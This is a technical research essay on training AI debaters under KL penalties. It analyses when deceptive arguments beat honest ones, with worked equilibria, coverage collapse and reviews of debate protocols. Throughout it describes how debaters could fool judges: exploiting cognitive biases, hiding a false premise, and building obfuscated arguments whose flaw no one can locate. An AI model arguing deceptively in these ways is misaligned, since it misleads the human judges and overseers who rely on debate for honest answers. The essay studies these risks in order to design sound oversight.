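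Judges may also reward the appearance of a good argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, committing fallacies or playing on the judge's first impressions. The rewritten speeches sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The experimenters kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so rewrites chosen without this filter would probably shift verdicts less.

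Raising the probability of winning by 0.086 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.4 at β = 0.1, and by about 5,400 at β = 0.01. With a weak KL penalty, even a modest bias in the judge can outweigh a large difference in prior probability. The bias helped both sides, so it favours rhetoric over plain speech rather than falsehood over truth. But an honest debater can't use fallacies even when its answer is right, so it gives up some of the advantage.

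### What an imitator cannot rule out

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse the KL cost of a strategy using the length of its description. They ask how well a KL limit restrains a reward-seeking model when the reference policy is only an imitation of trusted people. Their imitator is an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computable way of predicting the people's next action a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the people's actions, and its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

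Their Theorem 1 states that after an unprecedented event $E$, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator, however well the people it imitates behaved. The first debate about a new kind of problem could be such an event.

Take any predictor $\nu$ that the imitator considers. Construct a second predictor, $\nu'$, that agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then expects the near-optimal policy, $\pi^*$. The program for $\nu'$ is the program for $\nu$ plus some extra instructions, whose length in bits is at most

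$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$. The program has to recognise the event $E$ and compute the reward function $U$. The third term covers the number used to decide when the search for a good policy stops, which is the target reward $v$ multiplied by the probability $\xi$ that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search and the switch.

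Because $\nu'$ is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $\nu$, its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier evidence can change the ratio between their weights. The same is true for every predictor the imitator considers. All the weights add up to 1, so the modified predictors together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total, and every one of them expects $\pi^*$ from then on. For any sequence of actions $a$ after the event, therefore,

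$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The logarithm of $\pi^*(a)/\xi(a)$ is then at most $\Delta \log 2$, so its average, the KL divergence, is also at most $\Delta \log 2$, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. This bound is the familiar $\log(1/p)$, where $p = 2^{-\Delta}$ is the prior probability of switching to the new behaviour. The theorem as printed gives a looser bound because it divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying.

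The bound doesn't grow with the length of the new behaviour. More training data hardly helps, because its only effect is to make unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A model could imitate people faithfully, leave its KL budget unused until such an event occurs, and then use it to switch to the new behaviour.

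They also show that a debater can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose careful mathematicians never generalise from five cases, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives such an argument a probability of 1 in 1,000. A debater that always gives this argument has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the mathematicians.

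For a debater, the near-optimal policy is whatever persuades the judge most reliably. The theorem would put an honest strategy within reach if the judge rewarded honesty, and a deceptive one if the judge were easy to fool. It favours simple strategies, but "write whatever this judge will accept" and "write what your best reasoning supports" are both short descriptions, and neither is obviously shorter than the other.

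The brilliant proof and the perfect deception are both hard to find, but Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that searches through every possible proof therefore counts as simple, even if no computer could finish the search. A real base model can't perform that search, so both arguments may be far less probable than their short descriptions suggest.

The bound is also less alarming once numbers are put in. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits. An extra program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would allow a divergence of up to 69 nats, about six times the 11.5 nats for the five rigorous steps. Since this is only an upper bound, a strategy that people already use frequently can have a much smaller divergence than its description length implies.

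Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is unrealistic, but a language model they trained under a fixed KL budget did settle on a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. They propose replacing the predictor with a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible predictor gives it and asks for human help when the predictors disagree. A KL limit measured from this imitator would, with high probability, restrain a model at least as tightly as one measured from the trusted people. Nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, and it would presumably also raise the KL needed for original honest arguments, since predictors would disagree about those too.

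### Why deception might be expensive

A single false premise is easy to maintain only if nobody asks about it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players can see a photograph that the judge can't. The honest player says that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to claim it is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The honest player only needs to look at the picture, but the liar must invent an answer to every such question that fits everything said so far.

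An opponent can raise the KL cost of the deceptive argument by asking questions about its false premise, which accounted for 4.6 nats in the earlier example. If the reference policy gives an answer consistent with the premise only 20% of the time, each such answer adds 1.6 nats, and five questions raise the total to 12.7. That is more than the 11.5 nats for the five rigorous steps. The table gives the KL cost of the deceptive argument under other assumptions.

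| Probability of each consistent answer | No questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 20.7 |

The honest debater also has to answer questions. If each of its answers has a probability of 0.9, five answers add 0.5 nats, and honesty still has a slightly lower KL cost than deception whose answers each have a probability of 0.2. If each honest answer has a probability of 0.8, the five add 1.1 nats, and the two strategies have nearly the same KL cost. These probabilities are invented, but which strategy has the lower KL cost depends on how hard the opponent tests the deception. If the opponent asks four easy questions, the false argument may have the lower KL cost.

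The way the questions are put matters too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes cross-examination, a method developed in research at OpenAI in 2019. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to what was said afterwards. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle the details of its false account in advance or risk contradicting itself. Without cross-examination, it can wait and choose the most convenient interpretation of its earlier statement, so its answers need to fit only the questions that come up.

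Irving and colleagues found that commitment helps the honest side in a much simpler setting. Two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With four pixels, the honest program won 59.7% of games when the dishonest program could change which digit it claimed during play, and 85.2% when it had to name its digit at the start. The programs searched for the best move without any reference policy, so the experiment measures how much honesty helps a program win, but not its KL cost.

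The conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is also about winning. The paper gives the example of a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob only has to say which half, and Alice then has to divide that half and make another false claim. This repeats until they reach a single number that the judge can check.

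Irving and colleagues hope that, if the conjecture is true in general, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium. They require judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that under this rule optimal debaters would never lie, provided lies are easier to refute than the truth.

In the formula for a KL-penalised policy, this advantage raises the reward for honest argument but doesn't change its prior probability. The advantage depends on the judge recognising a successful refutation. Irving and colleagues worry that people may keep believing a false statement they already agreed with, and that training a model to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive.

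*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a model in which debaters can only reveal true facts, one per turn, to a judge who reasons perfectly but allows a limited number of turns. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal everything relevant, and the judge reaches the correct answer. With fewer turns, this is no longer guaranteed, and a debater can mislead the judge by choosing which facts to leave out. To refute such an argument, the honest debater may need to reveal every relevant fact, which takes many turns.

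### Obfuscated arguments

Bob's task in the prime-counting debate looks easy only because we assume he knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption often fails. When people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

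They use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a very large number that is the product of two primes but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater denies that it has any prime factors. It picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false would be able to factor the number. The honest debater offers a test showing that RSA-2048 isn't prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater replies that the proof has a mistake somewhere, though it can't say where. The two positions look almost the same to the judge.

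Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. Their honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest argument, the debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for the claim, uses the claim to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the finished argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find the error only 10% of the time.

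Obfuscated arguments undermine much of the case that deception has a high KL cost. The debater knows that its conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, so it has no specific fact to hide. It can answer questions about most steps just as an honest debater would, and five questions may add very little to its KL cost. Cross-examination catches debaters who shift their meaning, but Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscation.

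An obfuscated argument can still have a high KL cost, because it has many steps and the debater has to choose each one so that it sounds right and leads towards the wrong answer. If the reference policy would take each of 100 such steps with probability 0.8, the whole argument has a KL cost of 22 nats, nearly twice that of the false premise with five hard questions. The KL cost would be much lower if the reference policy already tended to produce long, plausible arguments for wrong answers, as it may well do on problems it can't solve.

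Honest arguments can become just as unwieldy. In two examples Barnes and Christiano give from the physics debates, less than half of the honest argument takes up about 30 separate claims. An expert often reaches an answer through concepts and intuitions that a layperson doesn't share, and then has to rebuild the case from simpler claims. Human text contains a lot of expert argument, but experts usually write for people who already accept the basics. Complete arguments that a lay judge could check line by line may be much rarer, so expert writing in the training text is weaker evidence than it first appears that honest arguments are easy to reach from a pretrained model.

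### What later protocols require

Later protocols deal with obfuscation by changing who has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to pick one of Bob's probabilities that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument hides a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she won't be able to show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob needs only about as much computation as Alice.

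This also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments. Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the probability of the main one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell whether an unstable argument is true or false. An honest Bob can still win, on average, against a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable.

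Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger result for the same class of problems. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her claims to examine. Suppose a statement counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the statement is actually false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says that exactly 50 do, Bob might have to check all 50 to find an error, but he can win by pointing out that a single error would overturn her conclusion. For sufficiently stable arguments, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgements only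 by asking questions and receiving answers.

A mathematical proof is about as sensitive as an argument can be, because one false step ruins it. If a proof has 20 steps and one is false, Bob's chance of picking it at random is 1 in 20. If each step rests on 20 smaller ones, and each of those on 20 more, his chance falls to 1 in 8,000. The competition problem is short enough for a judge to check every step, but many of the questions people want to use debate for are not.

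These theorems account for how much computation the debaters need, but not for how far they have to move from a reference policy. The stability requirement probably increases that distance for the honest side. Alice can make her case less sensitive by adding a second proof or an independent numerical check, but responses that include either are rarer than responses with one sound proof. In the earlier count, adding a check that the reference policy includes 10% of the time would raise the KL divergence needed for the honest argument from 11.5 to 13.8 nats.

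## Theory: a debate in which both sides pay to leave the base model

The guarantees for debate protocols hold at equilibrium, where neither debater could win more often by changing only its own strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if, at every equilibrium, the first debater answers almost all questions correctly. In their game, the debaters' reward depends only on the verdict. A KL penalty adds a second term to the reward, which creates a different game with a different equilibrium. In that game, a critic may rarely use a winning refutation because it is rare in the reference policy.

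### Best replies under a penalty

Call the first debater the proposer and the second the critic, and let $u(a,b)$ be the probability that the proposer's argument $a$ wins against the critique $b$. If the critic's behaviour is fixed, the proposer faces the one-player problem again, and its best reply is its reference policy tilted by the payoff. The same goes for the critic, whose payoff falls as $u$ rises:

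$$\pi_P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref},P}(a)\,e^{u(a,\pi_C)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_C(b) \propto \pi_{\text{ref},C}(b)\,e^{-u(\pi_P,b)/\beta}.$$

Here $u(a,\pi_C)$ is the average over the critic's critiques, and $u(\pi_P,b)$ is the average over the proposer's arguments. An equilibrium of the penalised game is a pair of policies that satisfies both conditions. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which studies such games for training on human preferences, points out that each player's equilibrium log-probabilities are those of the reference policy plus a term linear in the opponent's policy.

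*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) uses the same idea to model people who choose better strategies more often, but not always, and who expect the same of their opponents. It proves that such an equilibrium exists and fits the model to data from laboratory games. In the model's usual form, the probability of a strategy is proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\beta}$, which is the formula above with a uniform reference policy.

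Research on the board game Diplomacy replaced the uniform reference with a model of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) penalizes each player's payoff in proportion to the KL divergence of the player's policy from one trained to imitate people. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as high. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) combines this method with self-play. Two versions of the resulting agent came first and third by rating in a tournament with 62 human participants. *DipLLM* (2025) applies the same kind of search to a language model.

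Playing like a person is useful in Diplomacy because the seven players have to cooperate. Debaters don't have to cooperate, so developers use the KL penalty for other reasons.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

An ordinary zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but the penalised game has exactly one. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) derive this in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* from a general property of such games called strong monotonicity. A short proof also follows from the identity behind the tilting formula. By that identity, a policy's penalised payoff is lower than the best reply's by β times the policy's divergence from that reply.

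Let $V$ be the proposer's win probability, minus β times its own divergence, plus β times the critic's. The proposer maximises $V$ and the critic minimises it. Suppose $(P,C)$ and $(P',C')$ are both equilibria, and consider what happens when $P'$ meets $C$. Since $P$ is the best reply to $C$, and $C'$ is the best reply to $P'$,

$$V(P',C) = V(P,C) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P) = V(P',C') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(C\|C').$$

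So $V(P,C)$ is at least as large as $V(P',C')$. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the values are equal, both divergences are zero, and the two equilibria are the same. The proof still works if β differs between the proposer and the critic.

The theory requires the debate to be zero-sum. In *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a generator sends an answer to a discriminator, and both earn a point if the discriminator correctly guesses whether the generator was told to be correct or incorrect. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they can score perfectly by treating "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. The paper adds KL penalties to pull the players away from such conventions and towards the language model's original probabilities. Debaters who are rewarded for disagreeing can't settle on a shared convention in this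 way.

Even if the penalised equilibrium is unique, a debater might still win much more often by switching strategy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues prove a limit on this gain for two-player zero-sum games. At the penalised equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\beta\log(1/p_{\min})$ by switching, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of that player's rarest action. This bound is useless when the actions are whole responses, because the rarest response has a minute probability. But the same proof gives a bound for strategies: a debater that switched completely to a strategy with prior probability $p$ would gain at most $\beta\log(1/p)$ in win probability. The penalised equilibrium is therefore close to an ordinary one if the KL cost, $\log(1/p)$, of every strategy worth switching to is small compared with $1/\beta$.

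### A proposer and a critic

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The proposer answers the competition problem with either a rigorous argument or a plausible false one, and its reference policy produces each half the time. The critic reads the argument but can't tell which kind it is. It can write a generic critique, such as "this lacks detail", or look for a precise refutation, such as showing that a step divides by zero. Its reference policy writes generic critiques 99% of the time. The table gives the proposer's chance of winning.

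| Proposer's argument | Against a generic critique | Against a precise refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Deceptive | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Let $x$ be the share of deceptive arguments and $y$ the share of refutations. Deception wins $0.9 - 0.7y$ of the time, against 0.7 for honesty. Refutation wins $0.7x$ more often than a generic critique, because it helps only when the argument is deceptive. The best replies are then

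$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{0.2-0.7y}{\beta}, \qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y} = -4.60 + \frac{0.7x}{\beta},$$

where −4.60 is the logarithm of 1/99. Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium.

| β | Deceptive arguments | Refutations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 5.5% | 33% |

The first row can be checked by hand. With refutations at 9.3%, deception wins with probability 0.835, which is 0.135 more than honesty. Dividing 0.135 by 0.2 and taking the exponential gives odds of 1.96:1 for deception, or 66%. With deception at 66%, refuting gains the critic 0.46, which multiplies the odds of refutation by about 10, from 1:99 to roughly 1:10.

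Deception stops being advantageous once refutations make up two sevenths (28.6%) of the critiques. Raising the critic's refutation rate from 1% to that level requires a small divergence, at least 0.72 nats. But with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the critic's refutation rate would reach only 25% even if every argument it faced were deceptive. The critic can deter deception only if its β is below about 0.19.

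A tight penalty thus favors deception when refutation is the rare skill, but loosening it increases deception at first. With an extremely tight penalty, both debaters stay at their reference policies, and half the arguments are deceptive. As β falls, the proposer's policy changes first, because deception is already common and requires only a small change from the reference policy. The share of deceptive arguments peaks at about 66% near β = 0.2 and drops below half only when β is under 0.095.

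At β = 0.2, the critic could raise its win probability by 0.42 by always refuting, but this would incur a KL penalty of 0.92 (4.6 nats × 0.2), which makes it unattractive. At β = 0.01, always refuting would raise the critic's win probability by only 0.026.

Without any penalty, the proposer would always be honest, and the critic could refute anywhere between 28.6% and 100% of the time, because refuting an honest argument gains it nothing. As β shrinks towards zero, the critic settles at 28.6%, the end of that range closest to its reference policy. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) found this pattern in several small games with known solutions. When a game had many equally good equilibria, training ended approximately at the one nearest the reference policy in KL divergence. So even a very weak penalty can affect how a debate is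 played, although in this example it no longer affects whether the proposer is honest.

### When a tight penalty helps

Suppose that only 1% of the proposer's reference arguments are deceptive, while the critic's reference policy refutes half the time. The next table shows the resulting share of deceptive arguments in this case, in the first case, and in a third case where both skills are rare.

| Prior probabilities | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
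|---|---|---|---|
| Deception 50%, refutation 1% | 66% | 28% | 5.5% |
| Deception 1%, refutation 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% | almost 0 |
| Deception 1%, refutation 1% | 2.6% | 15% | 5.1% |

When refutation is common, deception loses from the start, and a tight penalty does almost no harm. It also gives the developers some protection if they have overestimated how well the critic refutes hard arguments. They may then be in the third case, where the tightest of the three penalties gives the least deception.

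The middle column of that third case is the worst because at β = 0.05 the penalty is weak enough for the proposer to learn a strategy that wins 90% of the time, while the critic has little reason to refute until deception is fairly common. A weaker penalty lets the critic respond to rarer deception, but β has to fall to about 0.005 before the share of deception is as low as it was at β = 0.2.

So it matters which of the two skills is rarer, and by how much. The first case seems more realistic than the second for problems that are hard for the model, because deceptive arguments include ordinary mistakes that happen to persuade the judge.

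### Different penalties for the two roles

The two debaters can have different values of β. In their Diplomacy work, Bakhtin and colleagues assumed during planning that players had a range of penalties, but their own agent chose its moves with a very small penalty. The table shows the share of deceptive arguments under the original priors when the debaters' penalties differ.

| | Critic's β = 0.2 | Critic's β = 0.05 | Critic's β = 0.01 |
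|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's β = 0.2 | 66% | 33% | 10% |
| Proposer's β = 0.05 | 85% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Proposer's β = 0.01 | 97% | 27% | 5.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the critic's penalty. Lowering only the critic's penalty from 0.2 to 0.01 cuts deception from 66% to 10%. Lowering only the proposer's raises deception to 97%, because the critic still can't refute it often enough to make it a losing strategy. Once the critic's penalty is low, lowering the proposer's as well slightly reduces deception, because the proposer can then abandon it more fully.

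The argument for giving the critic a weaker KL penalty depends on the example's payoffs, in which no critique does better than any other against an honest argument. A real critic with a weak penalty might learn to invent flaws that the judge believes, which would lower the reward for honesty. Developers can tolerate a dishonest critic only if honest answers still win.

The effects of separate penalties are also harder to keep apart when one model plays both roles. Kenton and colleagues mix responses from the two roles in every training batch, and both sets update the same weights. Developers could still apply a different β to each role's responses, but a habit the model learns as a loosely penalised critic could carry over to its arguments as a proposer.

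### Teaching refutation before the debate starts

Developers could instead make refutation more common by fine-tuning the critic on examples of precise refutations and then measuring divergence from the fine-tuned model. If this raised the prior probability of refutation from 1% to 20%, deception would fall from 66% to 35% at β = 0.2, from 28% to 8.6% at β = 0.05, and from 5.5% to 1.1% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.2, this would reduce deception about as much as cutting both debaters' penalties to 0.06.

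The critic still moves away from the base model, by at least 0.43 nats in this case, but it does so during supervised training, where the penalty doesn't apply. The developers can inspect the training examples in advance, which they can't do for strategies found by reinforcement learning. They would also need to check the proposer, because training a shared model on flawed proofs may make it better at writing them.

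Starting from the fine-tuned critic isn't enough if the penalty still measures distance from the base model. Leal tested the initial policy and the reference policy separately and found that the equilibrium depended on the reference policy, not the initial one. The 20% prior would therefore help early in training, but if training converged, refutation would end up at the same rate as with the 1% prior.

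A more drastic option is to reset the reference policy to the current policy at intervals, as some game-playing systems do. In Leal's games, this usually led to an equilibrium of the unpenalised game. A fixed reference far from any such equilibrium left the players exploitable. But for debaters, repeated resets would remove the limit on how far they could drift from human text.

### What the example leaves out

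The biggest simplification is probably that the critic can't tell which arguments are deceptive. If it could, and looked for refutations only when they would help, it would refute nearly every deceptive argument at β = 0.05, and deception would almost disappear. At β = 0.2 it would refute only a quarter of them, and 53% of the proposer's arguments would still be deceptive. Real critics fall between being able to tell and not being able to, since they can read the argument but may not find the flaw, especially if the argument is obfuscated.

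More kinds of deception make the critic's task harder. If there were four kinds that the critic couldn't tell apart, each with its own refutation, a critic that always chose a refutation at random would be right a quarter of the time. That is less than the 28.6% needed, so deception would be worthwhile at any β. A debate over several turns is more complicated still because, as Sokota and colleagues note, the equilibrium for players who choose a whole plan at once generally differs from the equilibrium for players who choose again at each turn.

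The payoffs also assume a fixed judge, whereas Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier every round. If retraining cut deception's win rate against generic critiques from 0.9 to 0.75, the critic would need to refute only 9% of the time to make deception unprofitable. If the proposer found new blind spots in a fixed judge, the critic would need to refute more often.

Training may not reach the equilibrium. If each debater in the example jumps to its best reply, the two converge at β = 0.2 but cycle at β = 0.05. The proposer deceives, the critic refutes, the proposer turns honest, the critic stops refuting, and the proposer deceives again. Sokota and colleagues prove that when both sides have a penalty, sufficiently small steps avoid this cycle and the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Their proof assumes that each player knows how well every strategy would do, but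 a debater learns only from the responses it samples. If refutation had a prior of 1 in 100,000, a batch of a thousand critiques would usually contain none to reinforce.

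## Theory and small experiments: whether training finds a strategy it can afford

A strategy that makes up one in a million of the reference policy's responses has a KL cost of 13.8 nats, which a loose budget would easily allow. But training can only reinforce a strategy that it samples, and sampling this one takes a million responses on average. For a strategy with probability $p$ under the reference policy, the number of responses needed grows with $1/p$, while the KL cost grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

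| Prior probability | KL cost in nats | Average samples until it first appears | Chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In an earlier example, a rigorous solution took five steps of probability 0.1 each, and a false argument needed one premise of probability 0.01. The rigorous solution requires 2.5 times as much KL divergence (11.5 nats against 4.6), but it takes a thousand times as many samples to find. A KL budget of 12 nats allows either. If a training run samples 3,000 responses to the problem, about 30 will use the false premise, and there is a 3% chance that any will contain the rigorous solution.

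### Coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how easily a model $\pi$ produces the best responses by its coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to question $x$ that earn the highest reward. This is the number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over questions, so a smaller number is better. Hard questions dominate it. If the best response has a probability of 2% on half of the questions and one in a million on the rest, the average KL cost is 8.9 nats, but the coverage is about 500,000 samples.

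A cleverer algorithm can't always avoid this work. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner that can draw samples from the model and ask for their rewards. They define a coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, as the largest factor by which the best KL-penalised policy raises the probability of any response. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that in the worst case the learner must draw at least on the order of

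$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

samples, unless it asks for the rewards of a large fraction of all possible responses. In their construction, one hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can keep sampling from the reference policy until the response appears, or it can search through the model's possible parameter settings for one that makes the response likely. The search takes exponentially long in the number of parameters.

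The term with β reflects the limit a KL penalty puts on how much training can raise any response's probability. At β = 0.1, the best policy can't make a one-in-a-million strategy common, so little is lost if training never finds it. Lowering β lets the best policy use rarer strategies more often, but doesn't make them easier to find. At β = 0.05, the best policy would almost always use a one-in-a-million strategy if it always won and all other responses always lost, but training would still need about a million samples to see it once.

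The bound applies to the number of samples, not the number of verdicts. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that draws many responses but collects rewards only when a pair of responses differs enough from pairs already judged. That could help a debate with human judges, whose verdicts cost far more than samples. Under extra assumptions about the model, they show that a learner exploring step by step needs good coverage only of each next token, not of the whole response. For the five-step solution, that would reduce the samples needed from about 100,000 to about 10 per step.

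### Coverage collapse

A model can lose good coverage during training because each batch is sampled from the current model rather than the reference policy. Huang and colleagues studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. It reinforces responses that earn more than the current average, and common ones more strongly than rare ones. They proved that it can drive the probability of the best response towards zero while the average reward keeps rising, which they call coverage collapse.

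Their demonstration has three kinds of response. The best response earns 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16. A decent response earns 0.8 and starts at 1/3. A hundred poor responses earn nothing and share the remaining 60%. The model keeps a score for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Leaving out the KL penalty, one training step changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

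$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward, initially 0.33. The best response is 0.67 above average, which multiplied by 1/16 gives 0.042. The decent response is only 0.47 above average, but multiplied by 1/3 that gives 0.157. Its score therefore rises almost four times as fast, despite the lower reward.

Both scores go up, and the average reward rises as the poor responses become less likely. But the decent response's score rises so quickly that the best response loses probability. If the decent response reaches 99.5% and the best falls to 0.5%, the update to the best response's score is about 0.001, a fortieth of its initial size. The best response eventually recovers, after a long stretch in which the reward hardly changes.

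The calculation uses exact gradients, which weight every response by its probability, so bad luck in sampling can't be the cause. In the version for which Huang and colleagues prove their theorem, the best response starts with a probability of 1 in 6, so best-of-n would find it in about six draws. The decent response earns slightly less than 1. If it earns 0.997, then in any run that eventually settles within 0.001 of the maximum reward, the best response's probability must first fall to between roughly 1 in 390 and 1 in 8,100. If the decent response earns 0.9997 and the run settles within 0.0001 of the maximum, that probability first falls below 1 in 10 billion.

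A KL penalty to the original model doesn't prevent this. A strong penalty would preserve coverage, but it would also keep the model from moving most of its probability to the best response. A penalty weak enough to allow that shift also lets the decent response take over, and it pulls the model back only after most of the coverage is gone. In the demonstration, the penalty coefficient β was 0.042, and the model took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

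### A decent deception and a better honest argument

The responses in this analysis are abstract, so applying it to debate is an inference. Suppose the decent response is a plausible false argument that wins 80% of the time, the best is a rigorous argument that always wins, and the poor ones are muddled arguments that always lose. At β = 0.042, the optimal policy argues rigorously about 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats. Rigorous argument starts with a probability of 1 in 16, so training samples it often at first. Even so, the model would take thousands of steps to settle on it. If the developers stopped training when the reward levelled off, the debater would still be mostly deceptive.

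When coverage collapses, the model gets stuck on a strategy that earns nearly the best reward. In a debate, even that small loss of reward could matter, because a strategy that earns 0.8 could give false answers where one that earns 1 gives true ones.

The result depends on which strategy is more common at the start. Suppose the priors are again 0.0001 for honest argument and 0.01 for deceptive argument, and that muddled argument wins 20% of the time and deceptive argument 50%. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy uses honest and deceptive argument equally often if honest argument wins just under 55% of the time. But for honest argument to keep pace in the first steps of training, its reward would have to exceed the average by 100 times as much as the reward for deceptive argument does. Deceptive argument exceeds the average by 0.3, so honest argument would have to exceed it by about 30, which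 is impossible because the maximum reward is 1.

This arithmetic treats each strategy as a single response with its own score. Real arguments can be worded in many ways, and a language model's parameters affect all of them, so reinforcing one careful argument may well make others more likely. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist in practical training, but they haven't demonstrated it in a language model. In a debate, the critic may also learn to refute the false argument, which would lower its reward, but by then rigorous argument may have become so rare that training has to find it again.

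### Reference resets

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the reference policy to the current model, as in Leal's games, with a strong KL penalty between resets. Each round's target is then close to the current model, so training can reach it before the decent response crowds out the best one. The target multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, however common the response is. The best response therefore becomes more likely relative to the decent one in every round.

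The demonstration used β = 1.28 with resets of the reference. Each fully solved round raises the odds of the best response over the decent one by 17%, so about 30 rounds produce the shift that a fixed reference allows at β = 0.042. The model reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every 10.

If training solved every round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

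$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta},$$

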